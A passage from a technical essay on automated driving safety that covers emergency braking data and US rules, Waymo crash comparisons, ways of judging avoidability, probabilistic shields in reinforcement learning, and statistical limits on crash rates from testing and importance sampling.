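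The data show that some of the crashes older systems failed to prevent were avoidable. Effectiveness rose from 45.5 per cent in 2015–2017 models to 51.6 per cent in 2021–2023 models. If both groups faced similar dangers, the newer equipment would have prevented about six more crashes in every 100. Crash totals can't show how many more a better system could prevent.

Crashes that AEB causes are harder still to count. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, cites complaints of trucks braking for the shadow of an overpass or for a guardrail on a bend. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a live lane, which is the phantom-obstacle problem from the first section with a much heavier vehicle. Complaints can show that this happens, but not how often,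 because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported.

### The US requirement

In May 2024, NHTSA issued a binding federal rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, but it doesn't apply to new cars yet. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* describes its main requirements. A car must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and it must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a crash with another vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. At those higher speeds, the rule requires the car to brake but not to avoid the crash.

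NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The carmakers' association asked for changes and received only minor ones in November 2024. It sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Smaller manufacturers would have until September 2032. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The 2029 date stays in force unless NHTSA adopts the proposal as a final rule.

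The dispute is largely about how early a car should brake. Stopping from 62 mph (27.7 m/s) at 8 m/s² takes 48 m, so full braking must begin at least 1.7 s before the car would otherwise reach a stationary vehicle. A driver who means to steer around that vehicle can wait longer, because moving over by 2 m at a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² takes about 1 s. A system that meets the standard may therefore have to brake while an attentive driver still has time to swerve and perhaps intends to. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports the carmakers' association's argument that the standard would make cars with AEB behave unpredictably. NHTSA's rule includes tests meant to limit false activations, but they can cover only a few of the situations that might cause one, and earlier braking leaves less time for the sensors to confirm a hazard.

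### Driverless fleets

A driverless taxi has no human driver to correct the system's mistakes, so its crash record reflects the whole system, including any safety layers. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, has published much of the peer-reviewed evidence. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the company compared the taxis' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same areas (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). They reported that the taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

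The 85 per cent figure is much less certain than it sounds because it is based on very few serious crashes. The distance driven is too short to establish a death rate, since there is roughly one death per 80 million miles on American roads.

Critics of such comparisons object first that the company chose the benchmark. Outsiders can check the driverless crash counts, because operators have to report crashes to NHTSA, which publishes them. The human crash rate is harder to check, because many drivers never report minor crashes to the police. Waymo reports even light contacts, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to allow for the missing reports. NHTSA has estimated that about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, and correcting for this raises the human rate by 47 per cent. Without the correction, the 96 per cent reduction at junctions would still be about 94 per cent. For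 a fleet only slightly better than human drivers, the correction could determine whether it appears safer at all.

A benchmark of all human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without AEB. It is the right comparison for asking whether a city's roads would become safer, but it doesn't show that the taxi drives better than a sober person in a new car. A joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, addressed the age of the cars. Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of newer cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the cars' age explains little of the difference. These were liability claims, which measure how often someone held the driver responsible rather than how often the car crashed.

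In many of the remaining crashes, another road user hit the taxi. Waymo's 2023 account of its first million driverless miles lists 20 contacts, and in more than half of them a human driver hit a stationary Waymo car. In 2025, Kai Williams, writing for the newsletter *Understanding AI*, reviewed 45 later Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The taxi was stationary in 24 of them and was hit from behind by a vehicle in another seven, together 69 per cent of the total.

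A share of this kind can be high because the taxis rarely hit others, even if others hit them no more often than usual. Suppose that over some long distance a human driver hits ten vehicles and gets hit ten times, which gives a share of 50 per cent. A fleet that hits only two vehicles and gets hit ten times over the same distance has a share of 83 per cent.

A crash was not necessarily unavoidable just because the taxi was stationary when it was hit from behind. A taxi waiting at a red light can do little about a driver who fails to stop behind it, but a taxi may also be stationary because it has just braked hard for a plastic bag, in which case its braking induced the crash. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to know why the taxi stopped and how hard it braked.

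### How investigators decide that a crash was unavoidable

One way to judge whether a crash was unavoidable is to search for any manoeuvre that would have prevented it, as described in the previous section. The result depends on which manoeuvres the search includes. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 45 m from a stationary obstacle, can't stop in time even if it immediately brakes at 8 m/s², but it could still swerve into the next lane if that lane is free. A search limited to braking would wrongly classify that crash as unavoidable.

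The other way is to compare the car with a reference driver, as the benchmark in the previous section does. UN Regulation No. 157, which governs systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, contains a simple version for cut-ins. The system has to avoid a collision if the time-to-collision at the moment the other car enters the lane is greater than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ s},$$

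where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in m/s. The first term is the time-to-collision a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s² straight away, and 0.35 s allows for the delay before it does so. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The moment of entry is when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s before that.

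The careful driver from the previous section, also described in the regulation, takes 1.15 s to judge the risk and start braking, then another 0.6 s to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s². At the same closing speed, this driver needs a gap of 21 m at the moment of noticing the other car. That gap is measured earlier than the 11.8 m one, once the other car has moved 0.375 m sideways, so comparing the two distances makes this standard seem stricter on the other car than it is.

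Which of the two tests is stricter depends on how quickly the other car changes lanes. Suppose it has to move 1.15 m sideways to reach the regulation's moment of entry. If it moves at 1 m/s, the careful driver notices it 0.8 s before that moment and avoids a crash only if the gap is still at least 13.2 m by then. With a gap of 12.5 m, the formula requires the system to avoid a crash that the careful driver could not avoid. If the other car moves at 0.5 m/s, the careful driver notices it 1.6 s before the moment of entry, and the minimum gap needed to avoid a crash falls below 6 m. With a gap of 8 m, the formula does not require the system to avoid a crash that the careful driver would have avoided.

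A later version of the regulation adds a second driver model, developed at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It brakes gently as a situation becomes risky, before an emergency develops. It avoids more crashes, so more of an automated system's crashes would count as avoidable.

Waymo's reference driver, NIEON, is a model of a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Its response time depends on how quickly events contradict what the driver expected. The modelled driver reacts faster when a car ahead brakes sharply than when it slows gradually, because the danger becomes clear sooner. The standard is demanding, since no real driver pays attention all the time, but unlike a fixed reaction time, it accounts for how long a driver takes to recognise an unexpected danger.

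In 2021, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested Waymo's software on reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They replaced one vehicle in each crash with a simulated Waymo car. When this car replaced the vehicle that had started the conflict, it avoided every crash, which is not very surprising, since the software doesn't run red lights and isn't impaired by alcohol. When it replaced the other vehicle, it avoided 82 per cent of the crashes and made another 10 per cent less severe. In the remaining 8 per cent, another vehicle hit it from behind.

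A 2022 follow-up study compared the software with NIEON, the model driver, in conflicts that another road user had started. The model driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent, while the software avoided 75 per cent and reduced the risk by 93 per cent. If "unavoidable" means that the model driver would also have crashed, then 37.5 per cent of the collisions were unavoidable, yet the software avoided some of them. Both results are now old and come from a company testing its own software in its own simulator.

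The verdict also depends on when the replay starts. Take a car that hits a stationary lorry at 30 m/s without having braked at all, on a road where it could not swerve. An investigator can hand the car over to a substitute driver at any point before the impact:

| Replay starts before impact | Distance left | Brakes at once at 8 m/s² | Brakes at 8 m/s² after 1 s | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
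| 1 s | 30 m | Crash | Crash | Crash |
| 2 s | 60 m | Stops | Crash | Crash |
| 3 s | 90 m | Stops | Stops | Crash |
| 4 s | 120 m | Stops | Stops | Stops |

All 12 results are correct, and they concern the same crash. An investigator who starts the replay when the emergency brakes came on will often find that no driver could have stopped in time, because a late system brakes only when a crash is already unavoidable. If the replay starts several minutes earlier, almost any crash is avoidable, since the car could have taken another road. The fairest starting point is the moment when a working sensor could first have seen the lorry. If that was 4 s before impact, the car had time to stop and its own failure caused the crash. If it was only 1 s before, the question is whether the car should have been travelling at 30 m/s when it could see only 30 m ahead.

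Even from a well-chosen starting point, a replay usually moves the other vehicles exactly as they moved in the real crash. But if the substitute driver brakes 3 s earlier, the driver behind might brake too, or might hit the car. The simulator can count the original crash as avoided and miss the new one. Investigators can also model the driver behind, but then the result also depends on a guess about how quickly that driver would have reacted.

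## Bounding crash probability with a model

A layer that guards against every legal move by other drivers has to keep the car out of many states that are almost always harmless. If its designers know how likely each move is, the layer can instead keep the probability of a crash below a chosen limit. This requires a probabilistic model, usually a Markov decision process (MDP).

An MDP lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as the speeds of nearby cars. The earlier models let the driver in the next lane do anything within stated limits, whereas an MDP might give that driver a 2 per cent chance of cutting in during the next second.

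In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) estimate the probability of each move other agents might make by counting how often they make it in a given situation. Their example is a driverless taxi whose probability of colliding with other cars must not exceed 0.5 per cent, though their experiments used the game Pac-Man and warehouse robots. To keep the computation manageable, they model only what matters for safety, leaving out details such as which passengers the taxi still has to collect.

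### The crash probability of an action

Let $V(s)$ be the lowest probability of a later crash that any way of driving can achieve from state $s$. It is 1 if the car has crashed and 0 if the danger has passed. In every other state,

$$V(s) = \min_a Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the crash probability if the car takes action $a$ now and drives as safely as possible from then on. To find these values, a computer sets $V$ to 0 everywhere except in crash states and applies the formula repeatedly until the values converge.

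Suppose a car is closing on a slow lorry and can either brake or change lane:

- If it brakes, the danger passes with probability 0.98. Otherwise the driver behind gets too close, and even the best response then leaves a 10 per cent chance of a crash. So $Q = 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002$.
- If it changes lane, the lane stays clear with probability 0.95. Otherwise a fast car arrives, and the best response leaves a 20 per cent chance of a crash. So $Q = 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$.

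A shield with a limit of 0.005 allows braking and blocks the lane change. A limit of 0.001 would block both, again leaving the car with no permitted action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a threshold shield that overrides a command in automated valet parking when the estimated probability of avoiding a collision is too low.

Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one, which is always allowed, so the set of allowed actions is never empty. Their shield allows $a$ if $\delta\,Q(s,a) \le V(s)$, where the designer picks $\delta$ between 0 and 1. In the lorry example, $\delta = 0.5$ allows actions with a crash probability of up to 0.004 and blocks the lane change, while $\delta = 0.1$ raises the limit to 0.02 and allows the lane change.

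This rule works badly at both extremes. If some action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any risk, for any $\delta > 0$. In an unrecoverable state, all actions are equally bad by this measure, so the shield allows all of them, including accelerating.

### Small risks over a long trip

A limit on each decision does not limit the whole trip. If each of 1,000 decisions carries an independent crash probability of 0.001, the probability of at least one crash is

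$$1 - (1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

At one decision per second, that trip lasts less than 17 minutes. To keep the trip's total crash risk at 0.001, the risk per decision would have to be about one in a million.

$Q$ does not solve this. It covers everything up to the end of the trip, but only on the assumption that the car drives as safely as possible after the current action, and the agent may not. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a harmless action or one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. At the last step, the chance is 10 per cent whatever the agent does.

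Suppose the limit on total risk is 20 per cent. One risky action followed by the safest behaviour has a total risk of $1-0.9^2 = 19$ per cent, so a threshold shield allows the risky action at the first step and, for the same reason, at the second. But an agent that takes both has a total risk of $1-0.9^3 = 27.1$ per cent, which exceeds the limit. The second risky action is acceptable only if the agent did not take the first, so the shield has to keep a record of what has already happened.

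### A guarantee for the whole run

A shield that allows no risk can keep every agent safe without interfering with agents that are already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general when the limit on the probability of disaster is strictly between 0 and 1. In their counterexample, the limit is 50 per cent and the agent lands in one of two places with equal probability. In each place, one action is harmless and the other is certain to end in disaster.

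An agent that chooses the fatal action in only one of the two places meets the limit exactly, but an agent that chooses it in both always ends in disaster. When an agent proposes the fatal action in one place, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with an agent that meets the limit. If it allows the action, it has to block the fatal action in the other place, which interferes with agents that choose it only there.

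A shield must therefore rely on an assumption about how the agent would have acted in situations that did not arise. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield is based on the assumption that the agent would have acted as safely as possible. In the counterexample, it allows the fatal action in both places, so it does not enforce the limit. Their pessimistic shield is based on the assumption that the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible. It enforces the limit, but in their experiments it was no more permissive than a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk.

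In the three-step example, suppose the agent tosses a coin at the first step to decide whether to take the risky action. The total risk is 14.5 per cent if it then behaves as safely as possible, and about 23 per cent if it behaves as dangerously as possible. If the limit is 20 per cent, the optimistic shield allows the coin toss because it assumes the safest later behaviour, while the pessimistic shield blocks it because it assumes the most dangerous.

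Heck and colleagues also build less restrictive shields that still enforce the limit. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of what the agent wanted to do. They add each logged choice, together with the history that led to it, if the worst agent the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. An online version starts without a log and must wait until each run ends to add choices. In the counterexample, adding them during a run would allow an agent in either place to take its fatal action, making disaster certain.

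These constructed shields guarantee that no agent, however bad, exceeds the chosen probability of disaster over the whole run. The guarantee needs no confidence level because it assumes the designer knows the MDP exactly. The table gives results for a simulated delivery drone controlled by an agent that ignored safety, with the probability of disaster limited to 20 per cent.

| Shield | Probability of disaster | Agent's choices allowed |
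|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | All |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limit on each decision | 24.0% | All |
| Built online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built from a log, ignores history | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The shield with a limit on each decision had no effect here. It met the overall limit in many of the other tests, but without any guarantee. The shield built from a log used the full 20 per cent, so a designer should choose a limit that would be acceptable if the car reached it. Speed was not a problem, as even the slowest shield handled about 700 checks per second, though the largest model had only about 87,000 states.

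### Spending a risk budget

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) tracks past risk by adding a budget to the state. At each step, the agent proposes a probability for each action and assigns that action a share of future risk. The shield checks whether the average assigned risk fits the remaining budget. If it does not, the shield mixes in the safest known action just often enough to bring the average within the budget.

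In the lorry example, suppose the agent selects a lane change and has a crash probability budget of 0.005. The lowest achievable crash probability is 0.002 after braking and 0.01 after changing lane. The shield would make the car brake with probability 0.625 and change lane with probability 0.375, because $0.625 \times 0.002 + 0.375 \times 0.01 = 0.005$. The car would then have to drive as safely as possible, since the budget left after either action equals the lowest achievable crash probability. The limit applies to the average over many runs, so an individual car may still take the riskier action.

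ProSh, as the method is called, needs no model in advance. It learns to estimate the lowest future cost of each action, where the designer decides what counts as a cost. Its guarantee for the expected cost is

$$\text{expected cost} \le \text{starting budget} + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

provided the starting budget covers the estimated minimum cost. Here $\Delta$ is the largest error in the learned estimates, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which makes later costs count for less.

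If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, the expected cost resembles a crash probability, except that discounting gives later crashes less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash 500 steps into the trip counts for less than 1 per cent as much as a crash at the start. The error term is a bigger problem because, at the same $\gamma$, an error of only 0.001 adds 0.2 to the bound, which is far too much for a car. The guarantee also has no confidence level, and developers would rarely know $\Delta$ for a neural network.

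The experiments were nevertheless encouraging. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained ProSh three times on each of six simulated robot tasks. In two tasks with a speed limit, it stayed within the safety limit throughout training, and in two where a robot had to circle inside a boundary, it did so after a few steps. In the hardest navigation task, it met the safety limit on average, but the variation between runs extended beyond it. Most competing methods exceeded the limit more often. One was at least as safe as ProSh but usually earned less reward.

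### When the probabilities are unknown

Nobody knows the exact probability that a driver will cut in, and a shield computed from too low an estimate can allow actions that are too risky. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses a range for each probability and requires the shield to work for every model whose probabilities fall within those ranges.

Suppose developers sample 1,000 similar situations and see no cut-in. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval that the paper uses puts the true probability of a cut-in between 0 and 0.37 per cent. But a model has many probabilities, and all their intervals have to be correct at once. If there are 1,000 of them, the method divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by 1,000, which raises the upper end of this interval to about 1.1 per cent. The shield has to allow for a cut-in probability that high, even though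 the sample contained no cut-ins.

If all the ranges contain the true values, any agent that complies with the shield has at most the chosen probability of breaking the safety rule over the whole run. The experiments used an overall confidence level of 95 per cent, so if developers repeated the sampling many times, all the ranges would contain the true values in at least 95 per cent of the resulting models. In the remaining cases, the guarantee does not apply, and the crash probability could be much higher than the limit.

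The method assumes that developers can sample every action in every state of the safety model, which in practice requires a simulator. They must also know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability a possible transition can have. If they know neither, no number of samples can rule out an event that has not occurred yet.

In tests on three kinds of simulated task, the robust shields met the required safety level, but the shield based on single estimates often failed to with small and moderate samples. With too little data, the ranges were sometimes too wide for any robust shield to meet the limit. Each measurement of safety came from only 15 runs, too few to confirm a low crash probability, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests.

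Sampling every dangerous action on a real road is unacceptable. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead collect data while the agent learns and periodically recompute the shield. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, and that the environment does not change.

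Their guarantee is weaker. They compare three ways of estimating the model, and only one gives ranges with a stated confidence (90 per cent in the experiments) after a finite amount of data. The default method gives no such assurance. In either case, the shield limits only the risk over a fixed number of steps ahead, to 5 per cent by default, and does not count risk already taken. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows those with close to the lowest risk available. During training, the agent also takes a random action at 5 per cent of steps without a check by the shield.

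In an experiment on how many steps ahead a shield must look, an agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. Without a shield, 40.1 per cent of the trained agent's runs were unsafe. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead did not change this rate, but one that looked 100 steps ahead reduced it to zero. A car's trip has no such fixed length, and a limit on crash probability over the next 100 steps still allows risk to build up over thousands.

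The results in the other tasks were mixed. In one where the agent had to avoid falling into a gravity well, the default shield cut unsafe runs from 99.2 per cent to about 4 per cent. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, about 8 per cent of runs were still unsafe with the shield, which mostly used its fallback because no action met the 5 per cent limit.

### Shielding a whole manoeuvre

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) assesses short programmes of actions, called options. Here, an option is driving to the next junction in a given direction. For each option, a neural network learns to estimate the probability that every step will be safe. If an option has ten steps that are each safe with probability 0.99, that probability is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. The shield then makes the agent less likely to choose options with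 low estimates.

The tests used LogiCity, a simulator of driving on a city grid. Pedestrians blocked the shortest route at school time, and one of the two maps also had a forbidden military zone. On the other map, the car repeated its previous action with probability 0.3 whatever the agent chose, so it might not stop in time if the agent braked late.

On the map with the military zone, a shield trained in advance almost eliminated safety violations during learning. A shield that learned alongside the agent had 87 per cent fewer violations than one of the only two other methods that reliably solved the task, and 83 per cent fewer than the other. On the map with the unreliable controls, the two shields reduced violations by 98 and 75 per cent, respectively, compared with a shield that checked one action at a time.

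These improvements are large, but they do not bound the crash probability. The shield makes dangerous options less likely without forbidding them, and Ascari and colleagues do not bound the error in the learned estimates. Risk also accumulates from one option to the next. If each of fifty options is safe with probability 0.98, the chance of at least one violation is 64 per cent.

The experiments also assumed correct safety rules and perfect sensors. The rules always count stopping as safe, so they cannot represent a crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped car. Ascari and colleagues suggest CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, as a next step.

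### Crashes outside the model

All these bounds cover only crashes that the model represents. Suppose its designers allowed for ordinary lane changes but not for a driver who cuts across from the hard shoulder. The shield could then keep the crash probability within 0.001 per trip in the model while the real car crashes more often. If such a cut-in happens on one trip in 500 and causes a crash half the time, it adds another 0.001 to the real crash probability per trip.

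More generally, if traffic follows the model until something unmodelled happens,

$$P(\text{crash}) \le p + P(\text{something unmodelled happens}),$$

where $p$ is the bound from the model. The model cannot supply the last term. Simulation crashes caused by an inaccurate world model are a mild form of the same problem, because there developers could at least compare the model with the simulator.

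The missing behaviour can be added to the model. The counting method of Jansen and colleagues assigns zero probability to any move that nobody has observed. They mention another formula, softmax, that would give every listed move some probability. A robust shield can go further and assume a range of probabilities. But someone has to think of the behaviour first, and a wide range for a rare event makes the shield block more actions. Robust shielding that assumes a known minimum probability can still miss a cut-in rarer than that minimum.

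Another response is to keep checking the model while the car drives. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) proposes monitors that raise an alarm when the model's guarantees may no longer hold, so that a safety layer or a supervising authority can respond. It argues that checking a single learned model is uninformative, because its numbers are almost certainly slightly wrong, and that it is more useful to check whether reality still fits within the ranges of a robust model.

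A simple monitor can keep a score that starts at 1. Suppose that under the model at most 1 per cent of encounters lead to a cut-in, and the designers worry that the true rate is 5 per cent. After each encounter, the monitor multiplies the score by 5 if there was a cut-in and by $0.95/0.99 \approx 0.96$ if there was not. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the model is right, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the car drives.

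If the true rate is 5 per cent, the alarm comes after roughly 70 encounters, including three or four cut-ins. That is soon enough to warn a fleet that traffic in a new city differs from the model, but too late to protect the car from the first cut-in. A behaviour that the model rules out could trigger the alarm at once, but the car may already be in an unrecoverable state by then.

*Alignment Monitoring* (2025) also considers how to test which of two models predicts better on average. A car could use such a test to switch from a model of dry-road driving to one of wet-road driving, if its designers had prepared both.

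Designers can also add a protection that does not rely on the same probabilities. The valet-parking shield in *Towards Responsible AI* works alongside an emergency braking system, which can still act if the shield has underestimated the risk from a pedestrian. A separate system like this is probably the most useful protection against sudden events, though braking has its own limits. Estimating how often unmodelled events happen requires driving data, because their frequency cannot be calculated from the model.

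## Bounding crash rates with tests

A test can reveal crashes that nobody thought to include in a probability model, as long as they can happen on the test road or in the simulator. The number of crashes also limits how high the true crash rate can plausibly be. Suppose a car has an unknown crash probability $p$ per run and completes $n$ independent runs without crashing. The probability of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5 per cent:

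$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After 50 crash-free runs, the 95 per cent upper limit on the crash rate is 5.8 per cent. A car that crashes in one run out of 17 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing the whole test. For a larger number of runs $n$, the limit is close to $3/n$, so it takes about 300 crash-free runs to support a claim that the crash rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 for 0.1 per cent.

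The runs have to be independent. If a simulator repeats the same traffic 50 times and the car responds the same way each time, the 50 runs provide no more information than one.

### One crash in 800 runs

If a test produces one crash, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which the probability of seeing at most one crash is 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05.$$

Bombarda and colleagues recorded one crash in 800 highway-env runs with their safety layer, which gives an upper limit of about 0.6 per cent per run. A similar calculation gives a limit per kilometre if crashes happen at random at a constant rate. In that case, the probability of at most one crash is 5 per cent when the expected number is 4.74. The runs covered about 1,075 km, so the limit is 4.74 crashes per 1,075 km, or about 4.4 per 1,000 km.

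These limits apply to an average over 16 combinations of road, agent, rule set and decision rate, each tested 50 times, not to each combination separately. Of the 800 runs, 600 took place on a single lane, where the gap in the layer's view that led to the crash can't occur.

| Runs with the layer | Crashes | 95% upper limit per run |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 1 in 800 | 0.6% |
| All three-lane runs | 1 in 200 | 2.3% |
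| Three lanes, agent trained to crash, 1 decision/s | 1 in 50 | 9.1% |
| Three lanes, agent trained to crash, 2 decisions/s, including 50 later runs | 0 in 100 | 3.0% |
| Three lanes, ordinary agent, both decision rates | 0 in 100 | 3.0% |

If one combination had a crash probability of 9 per cent and the other 15 had none, the average would be just under 0.6 per cent. The pooled result is therefore compatible with a car that crashes in about one run in 11 under particular conditions. But singling out a combination because it had a crash may make it look more dangerous than it is, since a single crash in 800 runs has to occur in one of the combinations. The known cause of the crash is a better reason than the crash count to treat the three-lane runs separately.

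### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-crash formula to deaths on American roads. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated fleet is no worse, the fleet would have to drive

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

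without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Waymo's 56.7 million driverless miles, reported up to January 2025, amount to about a fifth of the distance.

Bounding the rate of less serious events takes less driving because they are more common. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would support a claim that the injury rate is no higher than the human rate of reported injuries. For reported crashes, the equivalent distance is 1.6 million miles without a crash. The same report estimates the human crash rate at 382 per 100 million miles when unreported crashes are included, or about 0.0024 per 1,000 km. The upper limit of 4.4 crashes per 1,000 km from the highway-env runs is nearly 2,000 times higher, mainly because the test was short.

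Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet whose true death rate was 20 per cent lower would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference with 95 per cent confidence. For an 80 per cent chance, it would need to drive 11 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such calculations for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes separate upper limits for zero to ten fatal crashes. The 275 million miles escape this criticism because they come from the exact formula, and the 5-billion-mile example involves about 43 expected deaths, enough for the approximation to be reasonable. For a fleet with only a few deaths, the error is large, as the following calculation shows:

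| Deaths observed | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Limit by the normal approximation | Miles needed to support the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 2.64 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.33 | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.51 | 8.68 | 964 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 15.20 | 1,556 million |

If a car has no deaths in testing, the normal approximation gives an upper limit of zero for its death rate, however short the drive, so the car could be certified on its first day.

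Software updates make it harder to combine miles because the formula requires every mile to have the same crash probability. A developer will update the software many times in 12.5 years. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles with an old version and 75 million with a new one, without a death. For the new version alone, the upper limit is 4 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly four times the human rate. The developer can count all 275 million miles toward the new version only by assuming that it is no more dangerous than the old one.

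A weaker assumption, that the new version is at most twice as dangerous as the old one, lets each old mile count as half a new mile. The total is then 175 million miles, and the upper limit falls to 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. But other evidence has to support the factor of two, and a small change can have a large effect. A safety layer that brakes slightly earlier may prevent some crashes into the vehicle ahead while causing others from behind. Kalra and Paddock note that verifying a change in performance statistically takes many millions of miles.

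### Making rare crashes common

Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but a good driving system rarely crashes in a simulator either. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects the result for the change. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how likely each action by other drivers is in ordinary traffic.
2. Raise the probability of the dangerous actions in the simulator.
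3. Run the simulations and note which ones end in a crash.
4. Give each crash a weight that cancels the change made in step 2, and average over all the runs.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, give the reweighting formula for driving tests. Let $P(u_k \mid s_k)$ be the ordinary probability that the other vehicles take actions $u_k$ in state $s_k$, and $q(u_k \mid s_k)$ the probability in the altered simulator. If $C_i$ is 1 when run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimated crash probability is

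$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,C_i, \qquad W_i = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}.$$

Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard in one encounter out of 1,000, and the car behind then crashes 10 per cent of the time. The true crash probability is 0.0001 per encounter. In 1,000 ordinary simulations, the driver would brake hard about once, and there would probably be no crash. If the altered simulator makes the driver brake hard in half the runs, 1,000 runs contain about 500 hard stops and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimate is

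$$\frac{50 \times 0.002}{1000} = 0.0001,$$

which is correct. Its standard error is about 14 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 526,000 runs to be equally precise.

The gain depends on knowing which events are dangerous. Suppose one of the 1,000 runs ends in a crash although the driver ahead never braked hard. Runs without hard braking make up half the simulations instead of 99.9 per cent, so each has a weight of almost 2. That crash would add 0.002 to the estimate, twenty times the previous total. If no such crash occurs in the sample, the estimate looks precise but omits the main danger. If the altered simulator makes a dangerous action impossible, reweighting cannot restore the crashes that action would have caused.

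Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against this by always drawing some of the runs from the ordinary distribution. If a share $\alpha$ of the runs comes from the dangerous cases and the rest from ordinary ones, no weight can exceed $W_{\max} = 1/(1-\alpha)$. This lets them calculate an upper limit that holds with confidence $1-\beta$:

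$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}\,W_{\max},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the weighted results. The simpler formulas from the start of this section don't apply because a weighted crash no longer counts as exactly 1.

In the braking example, the estimate is 0.01 per cent, but this upper limit is about 1.7 per cent after 1,000 runs. A thousand ordinary runs without a crash would give a limit of 0.3 per cent. Almost all of the 1.7 per cent comes from the last term, which allows for unseen crashes with large weights. A developer who wants a guarantee rather than an estimate may therefore need far more runs than they would expect from the small standard error.

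### Splitting a crash into stages

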